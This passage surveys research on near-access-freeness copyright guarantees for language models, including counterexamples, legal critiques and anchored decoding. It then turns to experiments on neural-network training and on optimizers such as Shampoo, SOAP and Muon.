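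The average k per token was 7% of the entropy (the average uncertainty about the next token) for the larger models and 13% for the smaller ones. If k were close to its average for every token, the bound on the probability of reproducing a passage would shrink exponentially with the passage's length. Vyas and colleagues call this a crude interpretation. It is most doubtful for memorised text, where one model gives the next token a high probability and the other doesn't, so k is far above its average. The team did not measure copying in the text experiment.

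### Cohen's counterexamples

The NAF bound covers one prompt at a time, and under CP-Δ the value of k depends on the prompt. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2026) uses these two limitations to prove that NAF models can still allow verbatim copying.

Copyright does not protect the ideas in a work, so a prompt that describes a book's theme without borrowing its wording does not infringe. Cohen imagines a training algorithm that stores every work in a lookup table under a description of its ideas. If a prompt matches a description, the model outputs the corresponding work; otherwise it behaves normally.

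CP-Δ does not prevent copying in this example. Only one half of the data contains the work, so on the matching prompt $q_1$ outputs it with probability 1, and $q_2$ with some tiny probability, say $2^{-300}$. For every other output, the smaller of the two probabilities is zero, so after renormalising, the combined model outputs the work with probability 1. The theorem about CP-Δ still holds, but k is now 300 bits, so the bound on the probability of outputting the work is $2^{300} \cdot 2^{-300} = 1$, which is true of any probability.

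Capping k for all prompts doesn't solve the problem, because small leaks add up. In Cohen's other construction, the safe model flips a fair coin. The NAF model answers prompt number j with a coin flip slightly biased towards the jth bit of the training data. With k = 0.1, the favoured answer comes up about 53.6% of the time. Each answer is close to random, as NAF requires, but a user who repeats every prompt often enough can reconstruct the entire training set from the biases.

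Both models are contrived to leak, so although they prove that NAF is not sufficient to prevent copying, they don't show how often an ordinary NAF model would copy. Cohen concedes that NAF may still give useful protection in many natural settings. Other researchers, however, have obtained copies from image models protected by a variant of CP-k.

Cohen's alternative covers everything a user does with a model, over any number of prompts. It takes its name from clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product from a description of a rival's product without seeing the original. Each copyrighted work has its own clean room, a hypothetical setting in which the user has a model retrained without that work or anything derived from it. A user is β-blameless if they would copy with probability at most β in every clean room. Training is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user copies with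 probability at most κ when using the real model.

Cohen proves that differentially private training meets this standard if no two training examples derive from the same copyrighted work. If the data draws on N copyrighted works, κ is roughly $e^\varepsilon N \beta$. With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, keeping the real risk below 10% requires a β of about three in a billion. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a β of one in a million or one in a billion. The definition closes the gaps in NAF, but it relies on this assumption about people, which nobody can check, not even the user.

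### Objections from copyright law

Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, whom Cohen quotes, object that NAF misreads the law, because someone who copied a work can't escape liability by showing that they would have copied it from another source. Cohen agrees that the legal defence fails. If an output is substantially similar to a training example, the defendant had access to that example through the model, and a comparison with a hypothetical safe model doesn't change this. NAF can still help by making such outputs rare. Vyas and colleagues had left open whether courts would accept their approach.

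*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that both NAF and differential privacy are too strict in some ways and too lenient in others. They are too strict because the law lets authors take facts, ideas and methods from protected works, and sometimes protected expression, as in a parody. A NAF model has to stay close to a model that has never seen a given song, and that model is very unlikely to parody the song.

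One could let the safe model for the song learn from it in permitted ways. But the safe models for other works may not have had access to the song, and the NAF model has to stay close to every safe model at once.

The definitions are too lenient because protected expression can reach a model through other works. Andy Warhol made 16 portraits of the singer Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits but not on the photograph could reproduce Goldsmith's expression, although the definitions would treat it as having had no access to the photograph.

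Cohen accepts both points, but calls the claim that copyright reduces to privacy a straw man. A condition can prevent infringement even if it is stricter than necessary, but not if it is too lenient, so Cohen's theorem excludes training data with several works derived from the same source. This is a reasonable defence of a safeguard that a developer adopts voluntarily, but such a safeguard would still suppress lawful outputs.

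The same four critics have since proposed tests with Adi Haviv. In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) argue that memorisation is not the same as infringement and that evaluations should focus on outputs. They would ask four questions about an output, including whether something similar would arise without access to the original. NAF rests on much the same comparison, but they use it to assess risk, not as a guarantee.

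### The problem of duplicates

If a poem appears in both halves of the data, neither model is safe for it. Both may reproduce it, and in that case taking the smaller of their two probabilities does not prevent copying. Exact duplicates are fairly easy to find, but quotations and adaptations are much harder.

Vyas and colleagues suggest grouping similar works, by content or by author, before splitting the data. If a work can appear in up to m examples, they split the data into m + 1 parts, so at least one part doesn't contain it. For a poem posted on a thousand websites, that could mean 1,001 models, each trained on about a thousandth of the data. Cohen thinks that a developer could clean a dataset of tens of thousands of items, which may be enough to fine-tune an existing model, but that cleaning the data needed to train a large model from scratch is hopeless.

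### Safe models trained on licensed text

Vyas and colleagues also briefly mention the option of training the safe model on a smaller collection of vetted material that is licensed or free of copyright. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind. The researchers trained a small language model, TinyComma, on 169.5 billion tokens of openly licensed text and used it to restrain Llama 3.1 70B, a far stronger model from Meta that can recite passages from books.

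For each token, their method finds the distribution closest to Llama's whose KL divergence from TinyComma's stays within a set allowance. Any unused allowance carries over to later tokens. If the prompt looks like memorised text, the method starts with a smaller allowance. The sum of the allowances gives a NAF guarantee for the whole output.

He and colleagues tested the method on excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels, using six measures of overlap with the original text. Some settings closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between Llama and TinyComma. The best fluency score among these was 4.02 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for TinyComma alone. On biography prompts, up to 53% of the factual claims were correct, compared with 9% for TinyComma. Generation was only about 1.1 times slower than with Llama alone.

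The guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, points out that the allowance is set per token, so the total grows with the length of the output. At the setting used for these results, a 200-token answer has a total allowance of about 866 bits. A typical 64-token passage from a protected book has a probability of about $2^{-295}$ under the safe model, so a model could recite it every time using about 295 bits, which the guarantee would permit. The same was true of all 758 passages that Vijayavallabh tested. The theorem therefore does not ensure the reduction in copying found in the experiments.

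Vijayavallabh instead proposes drawing n complete drafts from the safe model and picking one by any rule. An output must be among the drafts to be picked, so it is at most n times as likely as under the safe model. With 64 drafts, that limit is a factor of 64, or 6 bits, however long the text. The bits still add up over many prompts, as in Cohen's argument, and after 38 prompts the bound no longer rules out piecing together a typical 50-token passage.

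The method also never uses the stronger model, so it can't supply knowledge that the safe model lacks. It scored 19% on a set of trivia questions, while anchored decoding scored 62% with an allowance so large that it was equivalent to running the stronger model.

Researchers have also applied NAF outside copyright. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) lists access control, privacy and resistance to poisoned training data among these applications. They also keep a model close to several others, in the hope that at least one of those behaves safely on any given prompt.

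## Experiments on how neural networks train

The copyright paper centres on a theorem, but most of Vyas's other machine-learning papers from this period describe experiments in which the researchers train networks that differ in one respect and compare the results. The first dates from Vyas's last year at MIT, and the rest from the Harvard postdoc.

### Kernels, noise and uncertainty

Theorists often study the neural tangent kernel (NTK) in place of a real network. The NTK is a linear approximation of the network around its initial weights, and under suitable conditions it becomes exact as the network's width approaches infinity. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran asked whether the NTK explains how fast a real network's error falls as the training data grows. If the error after training on n examples is proportional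 to $n^{-\beta}$, a larger β means that the error falls faster.

They trained an image network to tell dogs from horses and compared it with its own NTK and the infinite-width NTK. The network had a β of 0.307, compared with 0.185 for its own kernel and 0.213 for the infinite-width kernel. At these rates, halving the error takes about 10 times as much data for the network, 42 times as much for its own kernel and 26 times as much for the infinite-width kernel. Networks a quarter as wide and 16 times as wide also beat the infinite-width kernel. The team claims only that the kernel falls short in some cases, not on every task. A linear approximation can still be useful for small changes to a network's weights, and one of the 2025 optimizer studies computes a new one at every training step.

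*Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) compared how noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD) affects training on repeated and fresh data, using images and text. SGD estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples, so smaller batches give noisier estimates. Many researchers believed that this noise steers networks towards better solutions, based on evidence from training that repeats the same data many times. Large language models, however, are trained on most of their data only once. The study found that noisier runs eventually did better with repeated data, but with fresh data, larger batches gave a lower loss after any given number of steps. The only advantage of small batches in that setting was that each step took less computation.

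To check whether the noisy runs were still heading somewhere different, the team trained a 124-million-parameter language model with batches of 64 text sequences and switched to 512 after 2,880 steps. The loss dropped quickly and then followed the same curve, shifted in time, as a run that had used 512 throughout. After such a switch, the model's predictions differed from those of a large-batch model by no more than two large-batch models differ from each other. The team concludes that noisy training follows roughly the same "golden path" as noiseless training. They tested only three datasets, and for one of them they approximated fresh data with ten passes over randomly altered images. Vyas and co-authors later found that noise does affect which optimizer works best.

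In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024), Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues studied two reasons a model may be unsure of the next word. It may lack a fact, such as the country a lake is in, or the text may have many natural continuations. To tell these apart, they compared the model with a much larger one and counted the uncertainty as missing knowledge if the larger model was confident where the smaller one was not. They then trained a linear classifier to predict this label from the smaller model's internal activations alone.

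With LLaMA models of 7 and 65 billion parameters, the classifier scored 0.93 on Wikipedia text, on a scale (AUC) where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.79 on computer code, which it had not seen in training. These tests left out borderline cases, and including them lowered accuracy from about 85% to 75%. A second method, which needed no training, put a candidate answer in the prompt and measured how readily the model copied it. This worked moderately well on LLaMA but no better than chance on Pythia, another family of models.

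The labels are only as accurate as the larger model, which has gaps in its knowledge. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by using 100 factual questions and 100 that have no correct answer, such as those about nonexistent people.

### Adam and Shampoo

Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight: M, of its gradient, and V, of its squared gradient. With a step size η, it updates the weights W by

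$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\frac{M}{\sqrt{V}}$$

where the division is entry by entry. Weights with large gradients therefore don't take much larger steps than the others. AdamW, the usual version, also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Both treat every weight separately, although the gradients of weights in the same layer are often correlated.

Shampoo, which Vineet Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2018, takes these correlations into account. The weights of a layer form an m × n matrix, and so does their gradient G. Shampoo accumulates two smaller matrices over time: L, from $GG^\top$, which records how the rows vary together, and R, from $G^\top G$, which does the same for the columns. The update is

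$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,L^{-1/4}\,G\,R^{-1/4}$$

Storing the correlations between all pairs of weights would take a matrix with $(mn)^2$ entries, while L and R together have only $m^2 + n^2$. Computing their inverse powers is still slow, so in practice Shampoo recomputes them only every few steps and uses the old values in between.

### How SOAP works

*SOAP* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) starts from a proof that an idealised Shampoo, which uses the power −1/2 instead of −1/4, is equivalent to running Adafactor, a low-memory version of Adam, in a rotated coordinate system. The new axes are the eigenvectors of L and R, the directions along which the rows and columns vary independently. In these coordinates, the squared gradients in row i add up, on average, to the ith eigenvalue of L, and the same holds for the columns and R. Adafactor scales the gradient using only these row and column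 totals, so its scaling is the same as Shampoo's.

This suggested an improvement. The axes change slowly, so an optimizer can refresh them occasionally, but it can cheaply update the scaling at every step. SOAP does this, with Adam in place of Adafactor. Each step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient G and rotate it: $G' = Q_L^\top G\,Q_R$, where the columns of $Q_L$ and $Q_R$ are the current eigenvectors of L and R.
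2. Update Adam's averages. SOAP keeps V in the rotated coordinates. It keeps M in the original ones and rotates it at each step.
3. Divide the rotated M by $\sqrt{V}$, rotate the result back and subtract η times that from the weights.
4. Add the new gradient to the running averages L and R. Every f steps, recompute their eigenvectors.

For example, suppose the first gradient of a 2 × 2 layer is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad GG^\top = G^\top G = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 6 \\ 6 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

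The eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), and in those coordinates the gradient becomes

$$G' = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

With no earlier gradients to average, Adam divides each nonzero entry by its own size, which leaves 1s on the diagonal. Rotating back gives the update

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Without the rotation, Adam would turn all four entries of G into 1s, which would move the layer only along the stronger direction, (1, 1). SOAP moves it equally along (1, 1) and (1, −1).

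Rohan Anil and colleagues had described essentially the same algorithm in an appendix in 2020, but wrote that it did no better than Shampoo in unpublished experiments. Vyas and colleagues think details of their implementation may explain the different outcome, and claim only to be the first to evaluate the method systematically.

### The first tests, and the costs

Vyas and colleagues trained language models with 360 million and 660 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. They used batches of 2 million tokens, computed new eigenvectors every 10 steps, and tuned each optimizer separately. They also ran SOAP on shorter schedules to estimate how much training it needed to match AdamW's final loss. They found that SOAP needed over 40% fewer steps and over 35% less time than AdamW, and about 20% fewer steps and 20% less time than Shampoo.

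SOAP was also less sensitive than Shampoo to outdated eigenvectors. The two performed about equally well when they refreshed at every step, but SOAP got worse much more slowly as refreshes became rarer.

SOAP's advantage over AdamW depends on batch size. With batches of 256,000 tokens, SOAP took about 25% fewer steps and 15% less time. Doubling the batch size ideally halves the number of steps, but beyond some "critical" batch size the reduction gets smaller. SOAP stayed closer to the ideal than AdamW, so it is most useful when a developer wants to spread each step over many processors.

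But SOAP uses far more memory than AdamW. For an m × n layer, AdamW stores 2mn numbers, M and V, besides the weights and gradient. SOAP stores another $2m^2 + 2n^2$ for L, R and their eigenvectors, bringing its total to three times AdamW's for a square layer and more than five times for a layer four times as long as it is wide. Each step also requires extra matrix multiplications, which take time even when SOAP rarely refreshes the eigenvectors. In the first and last layers of a language model, where one side is as long as the vocabulary, SOAP doesn't rotate that side.

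### Muon, and a combination of the two

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, is SOAP's main rival. It doesn't store SOAP's L, R or V. If the averaged gradient M is factorised as $USV^\top$, with rotations U and V and a diagonal matrix S, Muon's update is $UV^\top$, which amounts to setting every diagonal entry of S to 1. In the 2 × 2 example, it gives the same update as SOAP. The two differ once there is a history of gradients, because SOAP averages the squared gradients over time and Muon doesn't. Muon needs half of AdamW's optimizer memory. It approximates $UV^\top$ with a few matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly.

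In a technical report on combining SOAP and Muon, Vyas and colleagues simulated random gradients whose columns differed in size by a factor of 100. Muon made the column sizes equal when the matrix was square, but a 3.4-fold difference remained when one side was four times as long as the other, and a 14-fold difference when it was 50 times as long. They therefore apply SOAP to the shorter side, then Muon to the result. This avoids storing the larger of SOAP's two matrices. SOAP's eigenvectors can also be up to 40 steps old with almost no loss in performance.

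In a 360-million-parameter setup, the combination reached a loss about 0.03 lower than Muon's. This compares the best of three runs of the combination with the best of 79 Muon runs, so extra tuning doesn't explain the gap. In another setup, well tuned for Muon, the gap was only about 0.005 at the default batch size. Training there was sometimes unstable until the team inserted a square root between the two operations. The team calls the experiments preliminary.

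### The Gauss-Newton studies

SOAP, Shampoo and Muon all use approximations of the loss function's curvature (how its slope changes as the weights change) that take little compute. To find out how much these approximations lose, Abreu and colleagues compared them with the Gauss-Newton method, which accounts for the curvature of the loss but treats the network as linear in its weights. The full Gauss-Newton matrix for a model with 150 million parameters would have over $10^{16}$ entries, so the team avoided building it. At each step, they made a linear approximation of the network and a quadratic approximation of the loss, used Muon to minimise the resulting function, and then searched for the best step length.

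With very large batches, this method reached the target loss in 54 steps, compared with 292 for SOAP. It isn't a practical optimizer, because each step contains a series of Muon steps, but it shows how much room there is for improvement. A version that ignored all interactions between layers needed only 78 steps, so most of the gain was available within single layers, where SOAP and Muon already operate. In the report on SOAP and Muon, Vyas and colleagues had written that they believed they were "fairly close to optimal" for methods of this kind. The later result suggests otherwise, although it doesn't include the combined optimizer.

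However, more accurate curvature information isn't always better. Every such optimizer uses a set of axes and a rule for scaling the gradient along them, and Liu and colleagues separated these two choices. They constructed a simple regression problem with two groups of d weights. All the weights in the first group interact, which makes steps larger than 2/d unstable, while those in the second don't interact, and steps of up to 2 are safe. With d = 100, the limits are 0.02 and 2.

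If an optimizer measures the curvature of each weight separately, without rotating the axes, it gets the same value for every weight. Gauss-Newton scaling then uses the small step everywhere and is slow on the second group. Adam does better because it divides by the size of the gradients, which settle at a different level in each group. This works only when the gradients have little noise. With one example per batch, Adam behaves like a weaker form of Gauss-Newton scaling. The team also found a non-linear problem where Adam's scaling does better than Gauss-Newton scaling even with the ideal axes and no noise. SOAP's use of Adam's scaling therefore does more than save the computation needed to measure curvature.

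### Smaller gains in later comparisons

A 40% reduction in steps is a speedup of about 1.67 times. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found smaller speedups when they compared ten optimizers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. The fastest, including SOAP and Muon, all multiplied gradients by matrices, but their speedup over AdamW fell from 1.4 times for models with 100 million parameters to 1.1 times for those with 1.2 billion. According to Wen and colleagues, earlier claims were larger because many researchers had compared their optimizers with a poorly tuned AdamW, and some had compared them partway through training, when the ranking can still change.

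Neither criticism fits the SOAP paper well, since the team tuned AdamW and compared final losses. Batch size may be a better explanation. At 256,000 tokens per batch, SOAP's own 25% saving is a speedup of 1.33 times.

Yu, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP*, found that SOAP can still give the best model and yet be slower than AdamW. They trained models of three sizes with batches of 500,000 tokens, and SOAP had the lowest average loss at every size. These are the results for 760 million parameters:

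| Optimizer | Final loss | Optimizer memory (GiB) | Hours to reach AdamW's final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.847 | 5.27 | 10.55 |
| Muon | 2.806 | 2.64 | 11.12 |
| SOAP | 2.791 | 23.73 | 22.66 |
| FOAM | 2.796 | 11.87 | 10.53 |

SOAP took more than twice as long as AdamW to reach the same loss, because each of its steps took 2.3 times as long. Yu and colleagues' settings probably explain part of the slowdown. They checked every 10 steps whether the eigenvectors were due for a refresh, while the SOAP paper refreshed them about once every 20 million tokens, which would be every 40 steps in this experiment.

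FOAM, their lighter variant, rotates only the side of each layer that receives the input and replaces V with row and column averages. The SOAP paper had already tested similar shortcuts, but its version rotated only the shorter side. Yu and colleagues found that the input side carries most of the useful information about curvature. FOAM also worked well with larger batches. When they raised the batch to 2 million tokens without adding data, AdamW's loss on their smallest model rose from 3.370 to 3.956, while FOAM's rose only from 3.309 to 3.364.

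### Models with billions of parameters

Vyas and colleagues had expected SOAP to work on much larger models but had not tested this. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), by Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA, reported that the published version did not work on larger models. With batches of 12.5 million tokens, the loss of a 621-million-parameter model spiked repeatedly before settling. An 8-billion-parameter model diverged.

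They traced the problem to outdated eigenvectors. The published code refreshes them every 10 steps and leaves out the current gradient when it does. Early in large-batch training, the gradients change so fast that the old eigenvectors no longer fit, and the updates overshoot. The spikes disappeared only when the code refreshed the eigenvectors at every step and included the current gradient in the calculation. This fix gives up much of SOAP's original advantage over Shampoo, its tolerance of infrequent refreshes. Vyas and colleagues had noticed in the report on SOAP and Muon that more frequent refreshes at the start of training made it more stable.

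NVIDIA also changed how SOAP estimates L and R. In the new version, KL-SOAP, the estimate of each matrix corrects for the other, so L averages $GR^{-1}G^\top$ instead of $GG^\top$. This makes the eigenvectors less sensitive to rounding errors. Vyas and colleagues had discussed the same formula in their report and thought it might speed up training.

With these changes, SOAP worked well at scale. On a model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token, KL-SOAP had a slightly lower loss than Muon for most of the run. SOAP and Muon both remained stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW got worse. Khona and colleagues recommend KL-SOAP over Muon when memory is not a constraint, though the difference in loss is small and they matched the optimizers' step sizes by a formula instead of tuning each separately. They also tested a model with 72 billion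 parameters, but only with Muon and AdamW.

### Uses outside language modelling

The SOAP paper left testing on other kinds of data to future work. Yu and colleagues trained a small image classifier with several optimizers. SOAP performed best, and Muon and the other matrix-based optimizers also beat AdamW by at least 6.5 percentage points.

Researchers in the physical sciences have also adopted SOAP. *Enhancing neural network extrapolation in thermo-fluid systems using steady-state solutions* (2026) uses it as the main optimizer for networks that model heat and fluid flow. *Beyond Adam* (2026) compares AdamW, SOAP, Muon and a SOAP-Muon combination on models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. The researchers tuned each optimizer separately, then repeated the tuning with force labels on 75%, 50%, 10%, 5% and none of the training examples. They also used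 the trained models to simulate moving atoms, since a low average error doesn't guarantee realistic motion. They present SOAP and Muon as a way to train such models faster and with fewer labels.
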